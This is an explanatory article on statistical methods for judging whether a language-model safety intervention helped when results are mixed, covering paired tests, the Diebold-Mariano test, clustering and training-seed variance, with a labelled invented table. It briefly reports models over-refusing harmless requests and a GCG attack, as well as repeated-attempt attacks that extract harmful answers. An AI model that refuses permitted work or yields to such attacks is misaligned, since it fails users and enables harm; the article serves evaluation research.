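# How to judge whether a safety intervention helped when its evaluation results are mixed

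## What a mixed result is and what "it helped" can mean

An *intervention* is a change in how developers train or oversee a large language model, intended to make it behave better. It might aim to reduce answers to dangerous requests, for example, or needless refusals. To find out whether it worked, researchers test the model with and without it in several *conditions*, such as different benchmarks, prompt formats, types of task or languages. The results are often mixed, meaning that the model improves in some conditions and gets worse in others. The researchers then have to decide what they can conclude, and "it helped" can refer to several different conclusions.

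In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) got a result of this kind. They wanted to know when to add safety material during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (word fragments) each, and introduced the safety material at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, a model trained only on text that counted as safe. The safety material consisted of harmful passages that another model had rewritten with an explanation of the danger, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and harmful text with a special tag scattered through it.

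The tag makes a second way of generating answers possible. Ordinary top-k sampling draws each next token at random from the k most likely tokens, with k set to ten in this study. SafeBeam instead extends ten candidate answers in parallel and drops the half in which the model gives the tag the highest probability of coming next.

A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so Sam and colleagues also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They gave each model ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether the reply complied, partly refused or fully refused. Introducing the safety material early slightly reduced over-refusals with top-k sampling but slightly increased them with SafeBeam, where the replies that did comply became more helpful. In their abstract, they report "no increase in overrefusal rates", which fits the top-k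 results but not the SafeBeam results.

The safety results also depend on the decoding method. Before any further training, the safest models under top-k sampling were those trained on the material from the 20% or 60% point, while SafeBeam worked best on models trained on it from the start. The ranking changed under GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, the 20% and 60% models resisted the attack much better, while with top-k sampling the timing made no noticeable difference.

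The over-refusal result may be real, perhaps because a model with longer exposure to the tag predicts it in more places, including harmless ones, and only SafeBeam uses that prediction. It may also be chance, since both shifts are slight. The two conditions don't measure quite the same thing either, because for SafeBeam the researchers added a category for answers that stop when the tag appears. And, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge, starting earlier also increases the total amount of safety material, so timing and amount change together.

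### An invented table

The invented numbers in the table below make these possibilities easier to distinguish, and the worked calculations from here on use them too. A researcher tests one model before and after an intervention in eight conditions, A to H, with 400 separate *items* (questions or scenarios) in each. Before the intervention, the model fails 30% of the items in every condition, or 120 out of 400. The *improvement* is the fall in the failure rate, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model got worse. An item counts as fixed if the model failed it before and passes it afterwards, and as broken if the model passed it before and fails it afterwards.

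| Condition (invented data) | Failures before | Failures after | Items fixed | Items broken | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 23% | 46 | 18 | +7 |
| B | 30% | 25% | 42 | 22 | +5 |
| C | 30% | 26% | 40 | 24 | +4 |
| D | 30% | 27% | 38 | 26 | +3 |
| E | 30% | 29% | 34 | 30 | +1 |
| F | 30% | 30% | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| G | 30% | 32% | 28 | 36 | −2 |
| H | 30% | 35% | 22 | 42 | −5 |

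In every condition, 64 items change verdict and 336 do not. In A, the intervention fixes 46 items and breaks 18, which leaves 28 fewer failures, or 7% of the 400 items. In F, the intervention also changed the model's behavior on 64 items, but it fixed 32 and broke 32, so the improvement is zero.

G and H are *reversals*, conditions in which the measured improvement is negative although the intervention helps elsewhere. A reversal does not establish that the intervention does harm in that condition, mainly because the negative result could be due to chance.

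### What chance does to a single cell

The model did fail 28 fewer of the 400 items in condition A, and that difference is certain for those items. The uncertainty is about whether it extends beyond them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. Another draw of 400 would have given a different number. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes in its *New Report* (2026) between *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of items, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population. Two models can differ significantly in the first without differing significantly in the second. Claims about whether an intervention helped are nearly always about the wider population.

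Chance also affects the model's answers. A language model samples its words, so it can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models in pairs on many evaluations and found that the noise from these varying answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of items. Training adds randomness too. In the invented table, item sampling is the only source of chance unless the text says otherwise. No two items in the table share a passage or a scenario, so they can be treated as independent. Questions that share a passage can't be. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one that treats every question as independent.

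The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For condition A, give each item a score of +1 if the intervention fixed it, −1 if it broke it and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. The mean of the 400 scores is 0.07, which is the improvement. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their mean, is

√(64/400 − 0.07²) ≈ 0.39,

and dividing it by the square root of the number of items gives the standard error, 0.39/√400 ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points. Since 64 items change verdict in every condition, the standard error rounds to 2.0 points in all eight. The square root makes precision expensive: to halve the error, the researcher needs four times as many items.

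Dividing the improvement by its standard error gives *z*. For condition A, z = 7/2.0 = 3.5, so the estimate is 3.5 standard errors above zero. The *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 3.1 to 10.9 points, and contains the true improvements that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly, and every assumption behind them held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value.

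The *p-value* is a probability calculated from z. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here the model is that the intervention makes no difference to the failure rate in A's population of items. If that were true, z would be at least 3.5 away from zero, in either direction, in about five of every 10,000 draws, so p is about 0.0005.

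The figure of 0.0005 is calculated by assuming that the intervention did nothing, so it can't be the probability that the intervention did nothing. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read these numbers, with more than 15,000 participants. They found misreadings in all groups, from students to researchers and teachers of statistics. Using confidence intervals instead of p-values reduced some of the errors, but error rates stayed high.

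Researchers conventionally call a result *statistically significant* when p is below 0.05, which for these data means a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. Condition A easily meets this threshold. The threshold sets the rate of *false positives*, which are significant results when the true improvement is zero. If the assumptions hold, 5% of tests on interventions that do nothing will produce one.

The convention does not limit the risk of the opposite mistake, which is missing an effect that exists. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. With a standard error of 2.0 points, a true improvement of 7 points would be significant 94% of the time, one of 4 points only 52%, and one of 2 points 17%. By Miller's formula, the smallest effect that a test can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points in this table. To detect a 3-point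 improvement with the same power, the researcher would need about 1,400 items per condition instead of 400. Miller's own example, which has slightly less variable scores, requires 969 items, and he suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

Low power can make results look mixed even when the intervention has the same effect in every condition. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two studies of the same real effect each have 80% power, one will be significant and the other will not in 32% of such pairs. If the true improvement were 4 points in two conditions of the invented table, this split would occur half the time. A reader who sorted those conditions into ones where "it worked" and ones where "it didn't" would be mistaking noise for a difference in effect.

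Counting how many benchmarks each model wins is no better. In Miller's own fictional table, a model named Galleon leads another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions. Galleon trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages. Dreadnought therefore wins two of the three benchmarks, and by larger margins, but the standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points, and only the MATH confidence interval excludes zero. Miller concludes that a careful analyst would lean towards Galleon being ahead. That goes a little far, because a difference that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily zero. The HumanEval interval for Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's runs from −7.2 to +1.0, which leaves plenty of room for Dreadnought to be much better at programming.

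### Four things "it helped" can mean

Even if the researcher knew the true improvement in each of the eight conditions, "it helped" would still be ambiguous.

"It helped" could mean that the intervention helped *somewhere*, meaning that at least one true improvement is above zero. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this for two algorithms compared on N datasets. The null hypothesis is that the new algorithm is better on none of them. Rejecting it shows that the new algorithm is better on at least one, but gives no evidence that the advantage is consistent. The invented table makes it easy to say yes quickly, because of A, and so does the habit of printing the best number in bold.

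"It helped" could also mean that the intervention helped *on average*. The eight improvements add up to 13 points, so their plain mean is 1.6, which again suggests a yes, though a weaker one. In a mean, the gains in A and B can offset the loss in H. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what the conditions are. If H were a rare prompt format and A the ordinary one, few would object. If H tested for help with weapons and A for rudeness, the mean would be a poor guide to whether the intervention helped.

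The claim that it helped *everywhere* requires a true improvement above zero in every condition, so it allows no such trade. F, G and H all seem to contradict it. Dror and colleagues consider this standard often too restrictive, because establishing it requires a significant effect on every dataset. As a compromise, they propose claiming that the algorithm is better on at least *u* of the N datasets, where *u* can be anywhere from 1 to N. In the invented table, five of the eight improvements are positive, though E's is weak, at only one point.

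These claims differ in strength. An intervention that improves results in every condition also improves the average, however the conditions are weighted, and one that improves the average must improve results in at least one condition. The reverse doesn't hold in either case. Because "helped" can describe any of these results, readers can easily come away believing a stronger claim than the paper has evidence for.

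A developer about to release a model usually cares most about a fourth claim, that the intervention will help *where the model will be used*. This is also an average, weighted by how often each condition occurs in use. Suppose that situations like H make up a share h of the model's use, and the other seven conditions divide the rest equally. The measured improvements then imply an overall change of −5h + (18/7)(1 − h) points. With h at one eighth, this is the plain mean of 1.6. Once h passes about 0.34, the change is negative, so the developer should expect harm in use even though the plain mean shows an improvement. For the pretraining study, this means that a developer who plans to serve a model with SafeBeam has little reason to be reassured by over-refusal rates under top-k sampling.

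Weighting the eight conditions is only part of the difficulty, since people may use the model in situations that resemble none of them. Even the claim that the intervention helped everywhere covers only the conditions in the table. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) compares this to automated driving, where engineers evaluate a vehicle for stated roads, weather and traffic and need further evidence to extend their conclusions to other conditions. On this view, the domain is part of the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) includes test inputs that represent deployment among the minimum requirements of a safety evaluation, along with a large enough sample and robustness that carries over to inputs outside the test.

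Many safety tests fail that requirement on purpose. Developers choose difficult, severe or adversarial prompts, as OpenAI researchers describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). This is reasonable because rare disasters hardly show up in ordinary traffic, but such prompts can be a poor guide to the direction of change in use. The researchers replayed past conversations with a new model before its release and compared the forecasts with what happened afterwards. For GPT-5.4, they examined kinds of misbehavior whose frequency in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while a baseline built from challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

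That is one developer's experience with one model, and it excludes smaller changes, whose direction would be harder to predict. Replayed traffic also goes out of date. The OpenAI researchers found that misbehavior rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed when a new model replaced it, although updates to system prompts make that comparison less clear. A developer who weights the eight conditions correctly one month may need different weights the next.

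## Testing a single difference: the Diebold-Mariano test and paired comparison

Each result in a weighted average may be partly luck. In the invented table, condition H is the worrying one because its failure rate rose from 30% to 35%. Before looking for a cause, the researcher should check whether a 5-point rise is more than chance would usually produce.

Economists faced the same problem with forecasts. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the example of two sources of inflation forecasts, a survey of professional forecasters and the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. The survey's mean squared error is 1.80 and the bonds' is 1.92, but one of them would have the lower error even if they were equally good in the long run. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed a test for whether such a difference reflects a better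 forecast or just luck.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The researcher first chooses a *loss function* L, a rule that turns each forecast error e into a cost. Squared error is a common choice, so that an error of 2 costs 4. For every period t, the researcher then subtracts the second forecast's loss from the first's:

d_t = L(e_1t) − L(e_2t).

Forecasters call this the *loss differential*. Its mean over all T periods, d̄, is −0.12 in the inflation example, in the survey's favor. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of d_t is zero, or in other words that the two forecasts have equal expected loss. They may still be very different forecasts. The test statistic is

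DM = d̄ / SE(d̄).

If the null hypothesis is true and T is large, DM approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so researchers can interpret it as a z-statistic.

The standard error needs some care, because the differentials of neighboring periods are often correlated. A forecaster who predicts inflation a year ahead, every quarter, issues four forecasts before learning how the first one turned out. One jump in oil prices can spoil all four, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. For forecasts made h periods ahead, Triacca, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy of two Forecasts*, gives the standard error as

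SE(d̄) = √{[γ̂(0) + 2γ̂(1) + … + 2γ̂(h − 1)] / T},

where γ̂(0) is the variance of the differentials and γ̂(k) is the covariance between differentials k periods apart. Suppose that the inflation example covers 100 periods and that the variance is 1. With independent differentials, the standard error is 0.10 and DM is −1.2. With forecasts made two periods ahead and a covariance of 0.4 between neighbors, the standard error rises to 0.13 and DM shrinks to −0.9. Neither value is close to significant, so the survey's lead could easily be luck.

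The test assumes that the mean and variance of the loss differentials stay the same over time, and that the covariance between two of them depends only on how far apart they are in time. Diebold stresses that it needs no assumptions about where the forecasts come from, so they can come from a survey, a market or a proprietary model. He also warns that the test compares forecasts, not the models behind them. Subtracting one loss from the other also removes whatever affects both equally, such as the shared part of any increase in a turbulent year.

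With few periods, the test rejects the null hypothesis too often. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a comparison of inflation forecasts, uses a correction that Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed in 1997, which multiplies DM by

√{[T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T] / T}.

With forecasts made four periods ahead, this factor is 0.82 for 20 periods and 0.98 for 200. The researcher then compares the corrected statistic with Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution. Forecasters often repeat the test at several horizons and must then decide how to combine the results. A model evaluation corresponds to the simplest case, h = 1, where the corrected test is exactly the paired t-test of introductory statistics.

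### Pairing the items

In a model evaluation, items replace periods. The simplest loss is 1 for a failed item and 0 for a passed one. Subtracting the loss after the intervention from the loss before it gives the same scores of +1, −1 and 0 that produced the standard error for condition A. Miller set out this approach for language models, with the paired standard error

SE_paired = √{Σ(d_i − d̄)² / [n(n − 1)]}.

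Researchers who skip the pairing calculate a standard error for each failure rate and combine the two as if the model had faced different items before and after. For condition H this gives

√(0.30 × 0.70/400 + 0.35 × 0.65/400) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 points. Then z is −1.5 and p is 0.13, and most readers would put the loss down to chance. The paired standard error is 2.0 points, which makes z −2.5 and p about 0.01.

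Both calculations use the same 800 verdicts. The difference arises because the model failed 98 of the items both times and passed 238 both times. A sample with unusually many hard items raises both failure rates and largely leaves their difference alone, but the unpaired formula counts that risk twice. In symbols,

Var(before − after) = Var(before) + Var(after) − 2 Cov(before, after),

and the unpaired formula leaves out the covariance. In H, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.64. Without pairing, the researcher would need nearly three times as many items for the same precision.

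Wang shows that z depends almost entirely on the verdicts that changed:

z ≈ (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken) = (22 − 42)/√64 = −2.5.

Pairing helps less when the systems have less in common. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly with or without it. Wang expects larger gains in controlled experiments on closely related models, such as one model before and after an intervention.

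Readers of a published table often have only the two failure rates, so they can't pair the results. Wang's rule of thumb for them is to use the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the score. Across many pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was about that large. For H, this gives a standard error of 2.3 or 2.4 points, depending on which failure rate is used, and a z of about −2.1, much closer to the paired result than to the unpaired one. But the rule comes entirely from tests of correct answers, so it may not hold for refusals or deception.

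### Items that belong together

The items in the invented table are independent. Suppose instead that H consisted of 100 scenarios, each in four wordings. The four results for a scenario would probably resemble each other, much as neighboring periods do in forecasting. Miller's clustered standard error for paired differences allows for this:

SE_clustered = (1/n) √{Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄)},

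where c runs over the groups, and i and j both run over the items in a group. The terms in which i and j are the same item add up to the ordinary variance. The others are covariances within a group, and they do the same job as γ̂(1), γ̂(2) and so on in the Diebold-Mariano test.

If every group has m items and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the *design effect*. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9. The standard error for H rises from 2.0 to about 2.8 points, z shrinks to −1.8 and p rises to 0.07, so the loss in H is no longer significant. The 400 items carry about as much information as 210 independent ones.

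Real values of ρ vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school math problem, and about 0.03 on SWE-bench Verified, where programming tasks share a software repository. These values describe a single model's scores, but the calculation for H needs the correlation between *differences*. Pairing removes the effect of a scenario's difficulty, which should lower the correlation, but it does not remove an effect of the intervention that all four wordings share. If the intervention makes the model misjudge one wording of a scenario, the model may well misjudge the other three too.

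The clustered formula also needs a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tested a similar method, which resamples whole groups, and found that its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time on 100 math problems from ten templates. On 40 programming tasks from two repositories, they contained it 53% of the time. With a single repository they never did, because one group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, these wider intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

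### Small samples

The normal approximation can fail even with independent items, because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes averages of many observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items to see how often CLT-based intervals contain the true value. With 100 items, the 95% intervals for a single model's score contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They contained it less often with fewer items, and the intervals for paired comparisons also contained the true difference less often than they should.

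The problem is clearest when a model makes no mistakes. If it passes all 50 items of a safety test, the estimated standard error of its failure rate is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, runs from 0% to about 7%.

For comparisons between models, they prefer Bayesian intervals. Their main simulations somewhat favor these intervals, because the true scores are drawn from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. When they changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones. Wang considers the errors at 100 questions important only in the extreme tails, and coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% would indeed change few decisions.

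In paired data, the number of changed verdicts matters more than the number of items. Suppose an intervention breaks five of 400 items and fixes none. The approximation gives z = −5/√5 ≈ −2.2 and a p of about 0.025, which is significant. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16, so the exact calculation, called the *sign test*, gives a p of 0.06. A safety benchmark with thousands of items can therefore be a small sample if verdicts rarely change. In H, with 64 changes, the exact p is 0.017 instead of 0.012, and the conclusion stays the same.

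### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang calls the variation in a model's answers to the same item *prediction noise* and the variation from the choice of items *data noise*. Their variances add up to the total variance. With one answer per item, the paired standard error covers both. If a researcher instead reruns the same items and uses the spread of the scores as an error bar, the error bar leaves out data noise because the items never change.

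Averaging several answers to each item reduces only the prediction noise. Suppose that prediction noise accounts for 0.12 of the 0.16 variance per item in H, and data noise for the remaining 0.04. With ten answers per item both before and after the intervention, the variance would fall to 0.04 + 0.12/10 = 0.052 and the standard error from 2.0 to 1.1 points. Reaching the same precision with one answer per item would take about 1,200 items. Wang found a gain of about this size when comparing two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, where averaging each item's results over five successive checkpoints raised z from 1.7 to 3.5.

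Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, unless the researcher wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, support this advice. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 reduced prediction noise, which averaging can remove, but increased data noise, which averaging can't remove, and the total stayed about the same.

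A researcher can check the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this test in its method. If repeated tests give significant results much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small.

Errors in grading are harder to deal with, because adding more items or answers won't average them out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three AI judges to grade answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small.

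Those figures are for average scores, and a paired difference should be affected less. If a judge is equally strict before and after the intervention, much of the effect of that strictness cancels. A judge that is lenient towards the style of answer the intervention teaches is a bigger problem, because this bias can shift many items in the same direction and would not show up when comparing a model with itself.

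### How the choice of loss can change the winner

The Diebold-Mariano test works with many loss functions, including ones that penalize errors more in one direction, but the researcher has to choose one. Suppose one forecast is off by 2 in each of four periods, while another is exactly right in three and off by 5 in the other. The second forecast has the lower total absolute error (5 against 8), but the first has the lower total squared error (16 against 25).

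Safety evaluations have the same problem. As *The Instability of Safety* (2025) points out, an attacker can repeat a request until the model gives a harmful answer. Suppose one model always fails on 30% of the items and never on the others, while another has a 5% chance of failing each item on any try. The second has a far lower average failure rate. But if the attacker gets ten independent tries at each item, the first model still fails on 30% of the items, while the second fails at least once on about 40%.

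Weighting failures by severity can reverse the result for H too. Suppose the 22 fixed failures each have a severity of 3, such as usable instructions for serious harm, and the 42 new ones each have a severity of 1, such as a crude insult. If all other failures keep their severity, the total loss falls by 66 − 42 = 24, or 0.06 per item. The standard error is 0.039, so z is about +1.6. The intervention therefore made the model significantly worse in H by failure count but slightly better by severity, though not by enough to rule out chance.

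Real models with the same error rate can differ in this way. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), Jason Wang, a different author from the one above, scored answers to 10,000 factual questions for severity. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time, but DeepSeek-V3.2's more serious errors were more often of the worst kind. Severity scores can also be wrong. In an audit of answers that AI judges had scored as moderate errors, about a third of the scores were too harsh.

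In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained one version of a model to refuse dangerous requests and another to help as far as it safely could, with larger penalties for more severe violations. The second version gave unsafe answers slightly more often on clearly malicious requests about illicit activity. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe, because a smaller share of that version's unsafe answers to malicious requests in general was highly harmful.

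That share is weak evidence on its own. A model that kept all its severe failures and added many mild ones would also have a smaller share of severe ones. To show that total harm fell, researchers need the average severity over all answers, with safe ones counted as zero. Yuan and colleagues' human ratings come closer to that measure. Reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior and rated a third fewer answers from the second version as clearly unsafe. But some of the prompts were harmless or ambiguous, so the ratings don't establish how the versions compared on the malicious ones.

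A significance test cannot determine how much worse one failure is than another, because that is a judgment about harm. Researchers should therefore fix the weights before they see the results. In H, the loss becomes a gain if each fixed failure counts for more than about 1.9 times as much as each new one, and someone who wanted the intervention to succeed could probably find a reason to use a ratio of 2.

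## What a test on one trained model cannot show

The result applies to one trained model, or *checkpoint*, however the researcher weights the failures in condition H, but people usually want to make a claim about the intervention itself. A second *training run* with a different random seed, the number that determines chance choices such as the order of the examples, would have produced a different checkpoint and perhaps a different result in H.

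Economists have had a similar argument about the Diebold-Mariano test. Diebold warns that it compares forecasts, not models, but much of the later literature uses it to compare models. Typically, an economist fits two models to the early part of a series, uses each to forecast the later part, and tests the difference in errors. To compare the models themselves, the economist also needs assumptions about them, such as whether one is a special case of the other and how they were estimated. Diebold's main objection is that splitting the series wastes data, because methods that use all of it are better at detecting differences between models.

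Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, replied that comparing models has been the most productive use of the test, and that holding data back protects against lucky fits. They simulated predictors with no real value and searched through models that used four of them. A single such model had a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a set margin on the data used to fit it. On new data, reaching the same 5% chance required a search through 4,845 models.

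### Checkpoints and training methods

Like Diebold's test, a paired test on items uses no information about how the results were produced. This makes it convenient for finding out which set of results is better, but it is a problem when the claim is about the training method and another training run could easily have given different results. Whether runs differ that much has to be tested empirically, and it depends on the method and the measure.

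The parallel fails in two ways. Fitting an ordinary regression twice to the same data gives the same model, but two training runs on the same data give two different models. Diebold's remedy of using the whole series doesn't apply either, because the only way to find out how other runs would have turned out is to train them, not to calculate it from one checkpoint.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a language model checkpoint, which they call an "artifact", from the "procedure" used to make it. Most research on BERT, an early language model, relied on a few released checkpoints. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT models that differ only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. To test an intervention, they recommend applying it to several of these models and comparing each modified model with the one it started from. Their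 method, the Multi-Bootstrap, repeatedly takes random samples of both the training runs and the test items, with replacement, and recalculates the average improvement each time. The spread of those averages reflects chance variation from both the training runs and the test items.

### Condition H with more than one run

Suppose that the true improvement in H varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The paired standard error of 2.0 points covers only the items, so for a claim about the method the researcher has to add the two variances:

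√(2.0² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 points.

Then z is −5/3.6 ≈ −1.4 and p is about 0.17. The checkpoint is still significantly worse in H (z = −2.5), but the same data are weak evidence that the method makes models worse there.

If the researcher trains five times, tests every checkpoint on the same 400 items and again finds an average loss of 5 points, the standard error is

√(2.0² + 3²/5) ≈ 2.4 points,

and z is about −2.1. The item error stays at 2.0 points because all five checkpoints face the same items. (This is the cautious case, since any part of it that came from the model's varying answers would shrink too.) Even with unlimited runs, z would only return to −2.5. With unlimited items and a single run, it would be −1.7. To have 80% power against a true loss of 5 points, the researcher needs a standard error below 1.8, which no number of runs can achieve with 400 items. With 1,400 items, five runs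 are enough.

The favorable result in condition A also weakens. With one run and the same standard deviation, its z falls from 3.5 to about 1.95, so none of the eight conditions shows a significant effect of the method. Testing in eight conditions does not replace repeated training, because one unlucky run can do badly in several of them at once.

### How much training runs differ

A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.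 They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs of each version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they could afford.

Their standard deviation of 4.4 points is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure rather than steady variation, since two runs nearly agree and the third is far lower. The variation also depends on the measure. All three models were equally consistent in reasoning in Greek, but the share of answers that missed the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. A standard deviation measured in one condition may therefore be badly wrong for another.

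Safety scores also vary with the training seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, although random sampling of the answers probably contributed to the difference. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, so one run would have been enough to show the direction of the effect. Temperature had a smaller effect. Llama complied more often on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the two settings overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed might have concluded otherwise. Most of the effects in the invented table are also small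 enough for a single seed to mislead in this way.

### Testing a model that nobody changed

Comparing an unchanged model with itself checks the standard errors and also shows how many apparent effects of training come from the evaluation. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Phantom Gains*, a study of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in three rounds of 256 mathematics problems each. One method, STaR, kept the model's solutions that reached the correct answer. Another kept the solutions that agreed with the majority of eight attempts, so it needed no answer key. For comparison, they also trained the model on a stronger model's solutions, which is called distillation. Besides average accuracy, they counted the individual problems that each trained model newly solved or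 could no longer solve.

With only one answer scored per problem, the unchanged model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine of 200 problems and gain it on six between two evaluations. This happened even though the temperature was zero, a setting meant to make answers repeatable. The main cause was that the server processed many requests together. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time in a separate test, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to four. Nine losses and six gains are not a significant difference in the paired test, since z is only (6 − 9)/√15 ≈ −0.8, but it would be wrong to treat each changed verdict as an ability lost or learned. On 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time, 19% of the verdicts changed. That is more than the 16% in each condition of the invented table, so a real model could change that many verdicts without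 any intervention. Without one, however, it would be very unlikely to fix 46 problems and break only 18, as in condition A.

Xu and colleagues instead took 128 answers per problem and, after the first evaluation, counted a change only when the share of correct answers moved clearly past one half. On the 200 problems, the unchanged model now lost one and gained none. STaR still did real damage by this improved measure. On the larger set, it raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but lost 106 problems, while the unchanged model lost about eight.

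A single baseline measurement can also mislead. Xu and colleagues tested whether training let a model solve problems that it had previously failed in all 128 attempts. When they retested the untrained model, it solved seven of 25 such problems, each with a single correct answer. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven, so the baseline appeared to be zero. But the study contained 11 evaluations of the untrained model, because every trained version started from it. Across all 110 ordered pairs of these evaluations, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems. Majority-vote training had scored 4.8%, which would have looked like a small real gain against a baseline of zero.

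Four baseline evaluations would not have been enough, because estimates from different sets of four ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%. Getting reliably within 2 percentage points of the full result took nine. Xu and colleagues eventually dropped the threshold and tested each problem against all 1,408 baseline attempts, controlling the false discovery rate. With this method, they found no gains in any of the 11 evaluations of the unchanged model.

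Testing an unchanged model can't show how much training runs differ, so Xu and colleagues also repeated the training. They trained the same base model with three seeds per method and scored each run on the same 175 problems. STaR improved accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Majority-vote training changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. With the first seed, majority-vote training lost fewer problems per problem gained than STaR did, but with each of the other two it lost more.

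The paper notes that these ratios of losses to gains spread about three times as widely across seeds as the confidence interval from resampling problems would suggest. That comparison understates the variation due to the choice of problems, because the interval comes from 1,163 problems and the seed results from 175. With 175 problems, the interval would be roughly 2.6 times as wide, so both the seed and the choice of problems would matter.

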